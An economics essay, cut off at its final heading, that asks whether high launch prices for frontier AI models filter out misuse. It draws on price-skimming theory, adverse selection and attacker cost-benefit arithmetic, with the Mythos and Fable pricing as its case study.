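# High launch prices for frontier AI models as a filter against misuse

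## What would it mean to use a launch price as a safety filter?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build frontier models and sell access to them over the internet. A company may launch a new model at a high price and lower it over time, a practice known as price skimming. Buyers with a high willingness to pay (the most a buyer would pay, which depends on their budget as well as on how much they value the model) then buy first, and the rest wait. The seller doesn't need to know who the buyers are, because they sort themselves by accepting or refusing the price.

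Frontier models can also help people do harm, so the same sorting might reduce misuse. A launch price works as a safety filter if the people who would misuse the model mostly can't or won't pay it, and can't get access some other way.

### How people pay for a model

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Programs send requests through an interface called an API to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The developer charges for the tokens that go in (instructions, documents, code) and, at a higher rate, for the tokens that come out. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from 31 August, listed the small model Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Opus 5, a stronger model, cost $5 and $25, and Fable 5.1, then the top model on general sale, cost $10 and $50. A job that reads two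 million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost $3 on Haiku, $15 on Opus and $30 on Fable. Customers paid half for batch processing, which returns results later.

Subscribers pay a flat fee rather than a price per token, and use the model through a chat window or a coding tool up to some limit. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic included it in its main subscription plans for two weeks at no extra cost, and planned to charge subscribers by usage after that. A high price per token does little to prevent misuse if people can get the same model for a flat fee.

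### What misuse covers

The harms vary widely in scale. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* (2023) records how users of the forum 4chan used voice-cloning software from the company ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to speak racist and violent lines; the cloned voices also enabled fraud. Three years later, researchers found that the image tool of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. The largest harms would come from cyberattacks and weapons, which Anthropic warns people could build with its strongest models.

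Different kinds of people cause these harms. A petty abuser has little money or persistence, and gives up or moves on when access becomes expensive. A determined attacker has enough money, skill or persistence to pay a high price or find another way. Someone making an insulting audio clip as a joke is probably a petty abuser, and a gang that lives off ransoms is probably a determined attacker.

### The claim in its strongest form

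A new model is arguably most dangerous in its first months, when few outsiders have tested it and defenders have not yet fixed the weaknesses it can find. A high price during those months keeps the number of users small enough for the developer to monitor. These users have money, and most pay with a card or company account that can be traced to them, so they have something to lose. People who would have tried the model for petty fraud or fake nudes drop out. Defenders know what a break-in would cost them, so they buy access and start fixing the weaknesses. As the developer learns how people abuse the model, it improves its safeguards and lowers the price, so honest users with small budgets lose access for some months rather than permanently.

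A launch price doesn't have to stop everyone to work as a filter. Anthropic takes a similar view of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It doubts that it can prevent them all, and aims to make the remaining ones "slow and costly" enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. A high token price would similarly add to an attacker's costs. The delay would end eventually whatever the developer did. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an "access effect" in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, in which the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time, so more actors can afford to train one. A launch price can do little more than delay misuse, but the delay may give defenders the time they need.

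The claim that a high launch price filters out misuse assumes that harmful users are generally willing to pay less than honest ones. It also assumes that harmful users have no cheaper way to get the same capability, and that defenders can afford the model. The first assumption looks doubtful for the worst harms, since Anthropic says its worries include "well-resourced malicious actors" in biology and adversaries who stand to profit from cyberattacks.

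### Who has argued for it

Nobody seems to have defended the whole claim at length, but its central idea appears in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Release* distinguishes making a model available, which a developer does by releasing it, from making it accessible, which depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, APIs and the skill they demand) and utility (for instance, which languages the model handles well). Price belongs under resourcing, where the paper notes that the cost of large or high-quality outputs can deter malicious actors, but that high costs also deter ordinary users and make the benefits unequal. It adds that malicious actors can misuse free credits. Generous giveaways could therefore weaken a high list price as a filter.

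In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) said that the cost of hardware or tokens may mean that fewer researchers can use a model, but also that fewer harmful actors can. Neither the talk nor the related paper measures either effect, and the wording leaves open whether price is a filter at all. To be a filter, a price has to drive away a larger share of harmful users than of honest ones. Suppose a model would have 1,000 honest users and 10 harmful ones, and a high price drives away 90% of each group. One harmful user remains, which is a real gain, but only 100 honest users remain. The developer could have had the same result by admitting a random tenth of its customers.

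Under the same framework, an API price differs from the cost of hardware. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run it cost $200,000 or more. That cost also shuts out most petty abusers, but anyone who pays it can run the model unobserved. With an API, the developer can monitor customers, limit their usage and cut them off. Part of the protection that seems to come from a high API price therefore comes from surveillance, which a developer could also carry out while charging a low price.

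Other writers have defended gradual releases with little reference to price. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps, from a version with 124 million parameters in February to the full 1.5 billion in November, and called this "staged release". Anyone could download each version, so the staging limited the capability available to the public, whereas a high launch price limits who can use a model. For models that people reach only through an API, the post *Staged release* finds that the term no longer has a precise meaning and covers almost any limited initial release that gives a developer time to notice and fix problems. The post questions the benefit, arguing that small advances hardly need staging and that it adds little where a developer already tests its models well and monitors their use, but matters more where a developer does those things badly. If that is right,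 a high launch price would help most when a model is a large step forward and its safeguards are unproven.

In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht describes what he calls the canonical story of access under security constraints. Defenders get the model first and fix the vulnerabilities it can find. Customers whom the developer trusts not to commit crimes with it come next, and everyone else follows, perhaps only once the model is no longer the best. The pricing claim has nearly the same timetable, but in this story checks on customers, rather than price, determine who gets access early. Leicht discusses ability to pay separately. He thinks access may come to depend on it because computing capacity is scarce, and he regards the resulting exclusion as a harm.

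### Price, vetting and computing capacity

A single launch can restrict access through price, vetting and limited capacity, so the three are easy to confuse. Price excludes anyone who can't or won't pay. Vetting excludes anyone who fails a check on their identity and intended use, however rich they are. Limited capacity excludes people because the developer lacks the chips to serve them, regardless of their intentions. One way to tell which restriction applies is to ask whether a refused customer would get access with more money, with better credentials, or if the developer had more computing capacity.

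A high launch price can also reflect a shortage of computing capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected organisations on security grounds. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* supported using the model to find bugs before attackers did, but pointed to commercial reasons for limiting it to a small number of companies able and willing to pay a lot. Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models, and chips used for Mythos could not be used for anything else. Opening the model to subscribers, who don't pay by usage, would have made the shortage worse. A narrow release also made distillation (training a rival model on a stronger model's outputs) harder, which protected Anthropic's ability to charge high prices later. These reasons would apply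 equally to a company with no interest in safety, so a high launch price is poor evidence of a safety motive.

Fable 5 is an example of a capacity gate on its own. Anthropic gave API customers full access on the first day, but planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. It attributed these steps to uncertain demand and did not cite misuse as a reason.

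### What the Mythos prices show

Mythos looks at first like a test of the claim, since its price started high and fell steeply while access widened.

| Model | Launch | Price per million tokens, input / output | Who could use it | Version on general sale at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 / $125 | Project Glasswing participants | None |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | $10 / $50 | Glasswing partners, with some biologists to follow | Fable 5 |
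| Mythos 5.1 | By 31 August 2026 | $10 / $50 | A small set of vetted organisations | Fable 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | From $8 / $40 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | Fable 5.2 |

The job priced at $30 on Fable 5.1 would have cost $75 on Mythos Preview and now costs $24 on Mythos 5.2. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the latest price cut came on 9 November. Leicht had written in the spring that a second Mythos would cost more than the first. Instead, the price has fallen by about two-thirds, at least per token.

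But every one of these models required vetting for access, so the price path alone is not evidence of skimming or a safety effect. Outsiders could not buy access to Mythos Preview at any price. Participants did not have to show much willingness to pay either, because Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to cover them during the preview, according to its *Project Glasswing*. Access also widened without a price cut. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* indicates that the company had extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries before Mythos 5 appeared. US export controls later interrupted access to Mythos 5, and the government's approval restored it for a set of American organisations.

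The clearest example is Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model at the same price. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The safeguards had changed since then. Separate AI systems called classifiers now monitor Fable's traffic and pass requests about hacking, biology or distillation to a weaker model. Classifiers screen requests, while price and vetting screen people. The arrangement was still in place in November, when the generally available model cost the same $8 and $40 as the version for vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If Anthropic had relied on price to keep dangerous users out, the version with fewer safeguards should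 have cost more.

In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) describes the November price cut as part of a price war. The cut put Anthropic's price 20% below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for ordinary use, at a time when Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed. Anthropic never put a Mythos-class model on open sale at $25 and $125, so the series has no example of a high price acting alone as a filter against misuse.

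### Has any developer named price as a safeguard?

No developer of a frontier language model appears to have said that a high launch price protects against misuse. Anthropic attributes that protection to vetting and safeguards, and it presented the cheaper June launch as a step towards reaching as many users as possible, as quickly and safely as it could.

Two companies with other products have come closer to using price as a safety filter. After the 4chan episode in 2023, ElevenLabs blamed "free anonymous accounts" and restricted voice cloning to paying customers. It admitted, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse", but expected it to make users less anonymous. In January 2026, X limited Grok's image tool on its social network to paying subscribers. Its UK managing director, Jonathan Lewis, called this "an extra layer of protection"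 in Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, because it tied the feature to identifiable people whom the company could hold accountable. Both companies wanted payment to identify users. Their reasoning supports charging something but not charging a lot, because a small payment identifies a user about as well as a large one.

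## How does a falling price sort buyers by willingness to pay?

A small payment may be enough to identify a customer, but a high launch price also ranks customers by how much they will pay. Economists treat this ranking as a kind of price discrimination. *Price Discrimination* (Varian, 1987) uses George Stigler's definition, in which a seller discriminates when its prices for similar goods are out of proportion to what the goods cost to make. Stigler's example was a book that sells for $15 in hardback and $5 in paperback, a larger gap than the difference in binding costs can explain. Publishers usually release the hardback first, so this is also an example of price skimming.

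Price discrimination requires three things, according to Varian. The seller needs some market power, because otherwise a rival will undercut the higher price. Buyers must differ in willingness to pay, and the seller must have a way to sort them. A cinema can ask for a student card, but a seller who knows nothing about its buyers has to let them sort themselves, for instance by when they buy. Finally, the seller has to stop people who buy at the low price from reselling to people who would have paid more. Services and electricity are inherently hard to resell. Access to an AI model looks like such a service, although resellers do sell it.

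### A two-period example

Imagine 100 possible buyers who each want one unit of a product that costs nothing to make. The most they would pay ranges evenly from 0 to 100. A seller who has to pick a single price earns the most by charging 50. Half the buyers pay it, and revenue is 2,500.

Now let the seller charge p₁ in a first period and p₂ in a second. Suppose for the moment that buyers don't look ahead, and that nobody minds whether money or the product arrives now or later. Everyone whose value is at least p₁ buys at once, and everyone with a value between p₂ and p₁ buys in the second period, so revenue is

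p₁ × (100 − p₁) + p₂ × (p₁ − p₂)

The remaining buyers have values from 0 to p₁, so the best second price is half of p₁, just as 50 was the best single price for values up to 100. Total revenue is then 100p₁ − 0.75p₁², which is highest when p₁ is about 67 and p₂ about 33. At these prices revenue is 3,333, more than the best single price earns. The top third of buyers buys at the first price, the middle third buys at the second, and the bottom third never buys.

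This plan falls apart if buyers see the price cut coming. Someone with a value of 70 would gain 3 by buying at 67 but 37 by waiting, and in fact every buyer would wait. For anyone to buy early, waiting has to cost something. Suppose, then, that buyers and seller both discount the second period by a factor of 0.8, so that a gain of 10 in that period is worth 8 now. The buyer who is exactly indifferent between buying now and waiting has a value v that satisfies

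v − p₁ = 0.8 × (v − p₂)

Buyers with higher values than this buy now, because delay costs them more. The others are still there in the second period, with values from 0 to v, so the seller will charge them v/2, and buyers can work this out in advance. Putting p₂ = v/2 into the condition gives p₁ = 0.6v. The seller's revenue, with the second period discounted, is

0.6v × (100 − v) + 0.8 × (v/2)² = 60v − 0.4v²

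This peaks at v = 75, so the prices are 45 and 37.5 and only the top quarter buys first. (As a check, the buyer with a value of 75 gains 30 by buying now, or 37.5 by waiting, which is worth 30 after discounting.)

| Buyers and seller | First price | Second price | Share buying first | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers don't look ahead, no discounting | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33% | 3,333 |
| Buyers don't look ahead, discount factor 0.8 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 37.5% | 3,125 |
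| Buyers look ahead, discount factor 0.8 | 45 | 37.5 | 25% | 2,250 |
| Buyers look ahead, seller commits to one price | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2,500 |

Discounting alone moves the first price only from 67 to 62.5. The rest of the fall, to 45, comes from buyers' foresight.

### Why expected price cuts weaken skimming

When buyers look ahead, skimming earns the seller 2,250, less than the 2,500 from charging 50 in both periods. The economist Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1979. If buyers differ in how much they value the product but not in patience, and the seller can commit to its future prices, it earns the most by keeping its price constant and making all its sales on the first day. *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Stochastic Values* calls the result surprising, since the seller could commit to a price cut far in the future. But even a distant cut tempts some keen buyers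 to wait, unless the seller lowers the first price.

A promise never to cut the price is hard to believe, though. Once the top half has bought at 50, the seller could earn more by cutting the price to 25 to reach some of the fifty people left. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would want to sell more at lower and lower prices, and buyers who foresaw this would refuse the high price. Under what economists now call the Coase conjecture, a monopolist who can change its price very often ends up charging roughly the competitive price almost at once. The two-period example shows the start of this. If the second period comes sooner, so that the discount factor is 0.95 rather than 0.8, the prices become about 48 and 46 and only the top 9% buys first. With many more periods,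 the opening price would fall towards the cost of production, here zero.

A weaker form of skimming can still work when the seller can't commit to future prices and buyers plan ahead. Besanko and Winston (1990), in *Optimal Price Skimming by a Monopolist Facing Rational Consumers*, found that the seller still does best to lower its price over time, but for any given set of remaining buyers it charges less than it would if they were short-sighted. In the example, with all 100 buyers present, it charges 45 instead of 62.5. Its second price is higher than with short-sighted buyers, 37.5 instead of 31.25, because more high-value buyers have waited. The paper also found that a seller who wrongly assumes buyers are short-sighted can lose a lot, by one later account up to 60% of its profit. If the seller in the example stuck to 62.5 and 31.25 and buyers knew it, a buyer would need a value of 187.5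 to prefer buying at once. No buyer's value is that high, so everyone waits and revenue falls to about 1,719.

Differences in patience can make skimming worthwhile even when the seller can commit to future prices. *Intertemporal Price Discrimination and Sales Strategy under Incomplete Information* (Landsberger and Meilijson, 1985) showed that varying the price over time is the best policy if buyers discount the future more heavily than the seller does. In *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, Yang (2022) lets patience differ between buyers. In one example (with the numbers scaled up here by 100), half the buyers are perfectly patient and have values from 0 to 100. The others have values from 100 to 200 but lose half the value if the product arrives a period late. The best single price is 100, which brings in 50 per potential buyer. If the seller also offers late delivery for 50, all the impatient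 buyers still pay 100, half the patient ones choose late delivery, and revenue rises to 62.5. Yang proves that adding a cheaper late option never earns more than a single price when buyers with high values tend to be more patient.

Foresight also weakens the launch price as a barrier. At a launch price of 67, only 33 of the 100 buyers would find the product worth its price. At a launch price of 45, that number rises to 55, but 30 of them wait because they expect a better deal later. Any of those 30 could buy on the first day if they needed the product sooner. So when buyers expect a price cut, the number of early customers understates how many people could have had early access.

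### Tokens are closer to rent than to a sale

People buy land or a hardback once, but users of an AI model pay for tokens every time they use it and never own the model, which is closer to renting. EconPort (2006), a teaching site for experimental economics, notes that under reasonable assumptions a monopolist earns more by renting out a durable good than by selling it. Suppose the 100 buyers in the example want one unit in each period. The best price is then 50 every time, which brings in 2,500 per period, whereas charging 67 and then 33 would bring in 2,222. In a one-off sale, the early buyers have already paid when the price falls, but here they come back and pay the lower price too.

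Repeated purchase therefore removes Coase's problem, since customers gain nothing by putting off this month's use, but it also removes the seller's reason to skim. If the price of tokens falls, the likely causes are lower running costs, competition or a change in demand. Goods that wear out are an intermediate case because their buyers eventually come back, and in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* this lets the monopolist keep some of its profit. A few uses of AI resemble a one-off purchase, such as translating an archive or checking an old body of code for errors, and someone with a job like that can sensibly wait for a cheaper model.

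Running a model also costs money, since every token uses chips and electricity. If each unit in the example cost 20 to supply, the best prices for short-sighted buyers with no discounting would rise from 67 and 33 to about 73 and 47. A high launch price may therefore partly reflect the cost of running a new model, and later price cuts may reflect savings on that cost. AI developers also pay a great deal for capacity, and theorists have found that the Coase conjecture can fail if a seller has to pay even a little for the capacity to produce, because the seller can then hold back supply instead of flooding the market.

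Market power is the condition that looks weakest for AI. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than three months after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* that the two cost the same. Anthropic's November price cut followed two months later. A developer that held its price high for a year, for safety or for profit, would lose many of its customers if a rival sold something as good for less. Dana and Williams (2020) modelled competing firms that sell in advance over several periods, and found that strong competition stops them from sorting customers by varying prices over time, unless they limit how many units they sell at each price. The model is only a rough guide because its buyers care less about price as time goes on, the reverse of a product launch. Still, developers short of chips already limit how much they sell.

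### Sorting by menu

A seller can also sort its buyers without waiting months, by offering several versions at once and letting them choose. Suppose a monopolist sells a large AI model of quality 10 and a small one of quality 6, and ignore running costs. A firm will pay 10 for each unit of quality and a student 5. The student pays 30 for the small model. The large model is worth 100 to the firm, but the firm could gain 30 by buying the small one, which is worth 60 to it, so the seller can charge at most 70 for the large model. If the seller lowers the small model's quality to 4, the student pays only 20, but the firm would now gain only 20 by buying it and will pay 80 for the large model. The seller loses 10 on each student and gains 10 on each firm, so the change raises profit if firms outnumber students. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, show that a monopolist nearly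 always lowers quality in this way for buyers who will pay less for it, and often prices out those who will pay least.

AI companies offer similar menus. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page, customers can choose a speed as well as a model. In September 2026, the three sizes of GPT-6 cost as follows, in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Model | Batch or flex (slower) | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
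| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1 / $5 | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 / $0.25 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 / $1 |

The most expensive option costs 400 times as much per token as the cheapest. Not all of that is price discrimination, because small models are cheaper to run. But for Astra alone, the fast service costs four times as much as the slow one. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page, as of November, lists a similar range, from Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for short prompts up to Fable 5.2 at 80 times as much. It also offers up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price. Customers who can wait for their answers can thus get a large discount on the top models without waiting for a price cut.

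Zhong (2025), in *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, explains why speed and usage limits are suited to sorting buyers. If customers differ only in how urgently they need an answer, the seller earns most by giving them all the same full-quality service and limiting how much each may use. Patient customers buy a large allowance at a low price per unit, and urgent customers buy a small one at a higher price. On this account, sellers offer a range of model sizes for other reasons, including training costs and the suitability of different models for different tasks.

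Sellers can also sort buyers by volume. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) describes each customer by how much they would pay for accuracy on each task. The seller can't see these values, but under the paper's main assumptions it needs only one number per customer, an index that combines the value of the tasks with how many there are. In the paper's worked example the index is w√s, where w is the value of each task and s is the share of all possible tasks that the customer needs done. A customer with a value of 1 on a quarter of the tasks has an index of 0.5, and so does a customer with a value of 0.5 on all of them, so both choose the same package.

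The best price list in this example combines an upfront fee with a price per token. A customer with an index of 0.5 pays a small fee and twice what the tokens cost to supply. A customer with the highest index pays a fee more than eight times as large but gets tokens at cost. Customers with an index below one third, about 56% of potential customers, buy nothing. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, adds competition from open-weight models, which changes how many customers the leading company serves and how much they use.

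Offering a menu of versions at different prices can even remove the reason for a high launch price. In *Asymmetric Information and Differentiated Durable Goods Monopoly*, a seller that can't commit to future prices sometimes does best to sell some version to everybody in the first period. Customers can then trust that no cheaper offer is coming, because the seller has no one left to sell to. The model covers goods people buy once, so it fits tokens only loosely, but developers do sell cheap models alongside their most expensive ones.

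All these models describe buyers by how much they value the product and how much they mind waiting, but not by what they plan to do with it. A hospital may want to find the holes in its own network, while a gang wants to find the same holes to extort money from the hospital. If both value the job at 80 and are equally impatient, both buy on the first day at an opening price of 45, and neither does at 90. A falling price delays the gang longer than the hospital only if the gang values the model less or minds waiting less.

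## When does a high price remove harmful buyers, and when does it concentrate them?

Whether a high price keeps out buyers like the gang depends on how harm varies with willingness to pay. Let v be the most a buyer would pay for a month's access to a model, and let h(v) be the average expected harm per buyer at that level. At a price of $100, everyone whose v is at least 100 buys, and the total expected harm is the sum of h(v) over those buyers.

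As long as each buyer behaves the same way at any price, a higher price can only remove buyers, so total harm never rises. How well the price filters depends on how many honest users leave along with the harmful ones. If most of the harm comes from people with low willingness to pay (v), they leave first and the price filters well. If most of it comes from people with high v, the result is adverse selection, where mainly harmless people leave and the remaining buyers are worse on average.

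A slightly higher price raises the average harm per buyer exactly when the buyers it removes are less harmful than average. Suppose B people buy at the current price and do total harm T, an average of T/B each. If the increase removes one buyer who does harm h, the new average is (T − h)/(B − 1), which is larger than T/B exactly when h is smaller than T/B. This doesn't require h(v) to rise steadily, since a few very harmful buyers among those willing to pay the most are enough.

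### An invented market

In an invented example, a model has 9,000 potential legitimate users, who value a month's access at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. It also attracts 900 petty abusers, who value access at $0 to $100, and 10 crime groups that would each pay up to $20,000. Each petty abuser does 1 unit of harm a month, and each crime group does 1,000.

| Monthly price | Legitimate users | Petty abusers | Crime groups | Harmful share | Total harm | Harm per user |
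|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 8,820 | 720 | 10 | 7.6% | 10,720 | 1.1 |
| $100 | 8,100 | 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| $500 | 4,500 | 0 | 10 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Raising the price from $20 to $500 reduces total harm by only 7%, even though it cuts the number of harmful users from 730 to 10 and their share of all users from 7.6% to 0.2%. The crime groups did 93% of the harm, and they all stay. The higher price also drives away 49% of the legitimate users, so the average harm per user doubles.

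All of the benefit comes from the first $80 of the increase. Raising the price from $20 to $100 removes every petty abuser and 720 legitimate users, who valued access at $60 on average. Raising it further to $500 removes another 3,600 legitimate users, who valued access at $300 on average, but no harmful ones. A developer that responded to rising harm per user by raising the price again would end up with the crime groups as its only customers.

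The example also shows a weakness in the earlier test of whether a price drives away a larger share of harmful users than of honest ones. The $500 price passes when every user counts equally, because it drives away 99% of harmful users and 49% of honest ones, but the harmful users who leave account for only 7% of the harm, so the price fails when harmful users are weighted by the harm they do.

Changing a single assumption can make the filter work. If each crime group did 10 units of harm instead of 1,000, the $500 price would cut total harm from 820 to 100, or by 88%. Below the break-even point of 75 units per group, the price removes a larger share of the harm than of the legitimate users. If each group still did 1,000 units of harm but would pay at most $400, the $500 price would remove all the harm. So a high price works if the worst users are not much worse than the petty ones, or if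 they can't or won't pay much.

### The parallel with credit and insurance

Banks have a similar problem with interest rates. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed that a higher rate can reduce a bank's return because the safest borrowers drop out first. As a made-up example, suppose equal numbers of safe and risky firms want to borrow $100 without collateral. A safe firm's project always returns $120. A risky firm's project has an 80% chance of returning $150 and otherwise returns nothing, so it also returns $120 on average.

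At 15% interest, both kinds of firm borrow. The bank gets back $115 from each safe firm and an average of $92 from each risky one, or $103.50 per loan. At 25%, a safe firm would owe $125, more than its project returns, so it drops out. A risky firm still borrows, because it gains $25 if it succeeds and pays nothing if it fails. The bank now gets back only $100 per loan. It would do better to keep the rate at 15%. If it runs short of money to lend, it should turn some applicants away, even if they offer to pay more.

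In this model, a borrower is both keen and costly because someone else takes the loss if the project fails. Extortion is similar, since a gang's income comes out of its victim's losses, and the more damage it can threaten, the more it can demand. So for crimes committed for money, h(v) probably rises with v. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a rough indication of this by sorting nine types of attack by the attacker's capability. Its least capable attackers run invoice scams on small and medium-sized targets, while more capable ones also attack large enterprises with ransomware. Gangs that can extort large companies presumably have more money to spend, though capability isn't the same as willingness to pay. The link between v and h(v) is weaker for harms that earn nothing, such as abusive audio clips made as a joke.

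A bank at least notices when its borrowers get worse, because it loses money on them. A developer bears little of the harm its customers do to other people, so unless it looks for misuse, it will see a crime group that pays its bills as just another good customer.

The interest rate also changes what borrowers do with the money. Stiglitz and Weiss found that if a firm is indifferent between two projects, a higher rate makes it choose the one more likely to end in bankruptcy. A higher token price could have a similar effect on attackers, who would drop the schemes that earn the least per token and concentrate on those that earn the most. Total harm would still fall, but by a smaller percentage than the number of attacks.

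Another of their results is that if people take more risks as they get richer, a bank that demands more collateral can end up with riskier borrowers, because rich people can provide it most easily. Similarly, customers who can afford a high launch price have more to lose, but they may also be more willing to risk it, which weakens the argument that having more to lose makes them safer.

In insurance, the selection can go either way. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) describes the textbook case, in which people differ only in how likely they are to make a claim, so those who would pay the most for insurance also cost the most to insure. When the price goes up, the customers who are cheapest to insure leave, and the average cost per customer rises. If the insurer raises the price again in response, the market can shrink until nobody is left.

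But people also differ in how cautious they are. A cautious person may pay more for insurance and also take better care of their health, so the people most willing to pay can be the cheapest to insure. Economists call this advantageous selection, and researchers have found it in the American markets for long-term care insurance and Medicare supplement policies. Other insurance markets show adverse selection, and some show no clear sign of either. AI could have advantageous selection too, if the customers who value a model most are mainly large firms with legal departments and reputations to protect.

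A developer could look for this in its own data after a price cut by comparing the abuse rate among new customers with the rate among those who had bought at the old price. It should measure both groups at the new price, because cheaper tokens may also lead existing customers to misuse the model more. It would also have to weigh how serious the abuse is. Suppose the price in the invented market falls from $500 to $20. The average newcomer does only about a fifteenth as much harm as the average existing customer, even though about 14% of newcomers are abusers, compared with 0.2% of existing customers. Abuse rates alone would make the high price look like an excellent filter. Only 10 of the 4,510 existing customers are crime groups, so a developer that checked a sample of accounts could easily miss them all.

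### When is the model worth buying for an attacker?

So far v has been a given number, but for an attacker it depends on the attack. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an attacker's expected payoff is the chance of success times the value at stake, minus the cost of the attack. The chance of success depends on how much both the attacker and the defender spend. For someone deciding whether to buy a model, what counts is how much the model adds to what they could do without it. An attacker who cares only about money should buy if

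(added chance of success × payoff) − other costs − expected punishment > price per token × tokens needed

"Other costs" are whatever else the attacker must spend to use the model this way, and "expected punishment" is the added chance of getting caught times the penalty, expressed in money.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a successful attack pays $100,000 and the model raises the chance of success by five percentage points, which is worth $5,000 to the attacker. After $1,000 in other costs and $500 in expected punishment, $3,500 is left to spend on tokens. The highest price per token the attacker would accept is therefore $3,500 divided by the number of tokens the attack needs.

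| Tokens needed | Highest acceptable price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $3,500 |
| 10 million | $350 |
| 100 million | $35 |
| 1 billion | $3.50 |

At Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million tokens, the attacker would go ahead with an attack that needed 10 million tokens but not one that needed 100 million. Doubling the price would add $500 to the cost of the smaller attack and still leave a profit of $2,500. A per-token price therefore does little to deter misuse that needs few tokens. A threatening letter of 500 tokens costs 2.5 cents at $50 per million, and 25 cents at ten times that price.

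A per-token price matters more for attacks that process a lot of text for a small gain per victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Criminals have traditionally had to choose between a tailored attack on one rich target and a crude attack on millions of people. The paper argues that language models will let them tailor attacks to ordinary people as well.

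The researchers had language models search about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company, for passwords and card numbers. The most cost-efficient models cost roughly $60 to $100 for the whole job, or at most 67 cents per employee. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 in total but found far fewer passwords. At a hundred times the price, the models would cost $40 to $67 per employee, and many mailboxes would probably not be worth searching. A hundredfold difference is realistic, since GPT-4o mini was more precise at this task than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at a hundredth of the price. A high token price can therefore hold back such attacks, but only while no cheaper model can do the job.

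A fixed fee is better than a per-token price at stopping occasional abusers, but worse at stopping bulk abuse. Under a $200 monthly fee, someone who wants to make ten fake images pays $20 for each and will often give up. A fraud operation that makes 10,000 images, if its plan allows that many, pays two cents for each. Once paid, the fee does nothing to discourage further use. The invented market has a fixed monthly fee, which is one reason the petty abusers leave so readily. A two-part tariff like the one Bergemann and colleagues derived, with a large fee and cheap tokens for the heaviest users, suits a bulk attacker much as it suits someone translating text in bulk.

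Some attackers want something other than money. A fanatic who hopes to kill many people may value success so highly that the left side of the test exceeds any realistic price. But a high price can stop a poor fanatic, because a small budget keeps v low however strong the motive. The price would have to be very high, since someone with $1,000 who needs two million tokens can afford them at any price up to $500 per million. A gift or a stolen card would also remove the barrier. States, by contrast, have large budgets. Carlini and colleagues left them out of their analysis, partly because states already have all the resources they could need.

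A price that falls after launch can lead attackers to buy before honest users who would pay the same amount at launch. An attacker's advantage shrinks as defenders use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, so the attacker has more reason to buy early. In the earlier example of skimming, the price was 45 at launch and 37.5 later, and buyers discounted later gains by a factor of 0.8. An honest user who values the product at 60 gains 15 by buying at once and the equivalent of 18 by waiting, so this user waits. An attacker may also value it at 60 at launch, but only at 30 later because defenders will have fixed half of the weaknesses. Since 30 is less than the later price, the attacker would gain nothing by waiting, and so buys at once and gains 15. Defenders who fear an attack also have reason to buy early, but they may need many more tokens, because they have to check a whole system while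 the attacker needs only one way in.

### Other goods that harm third parties

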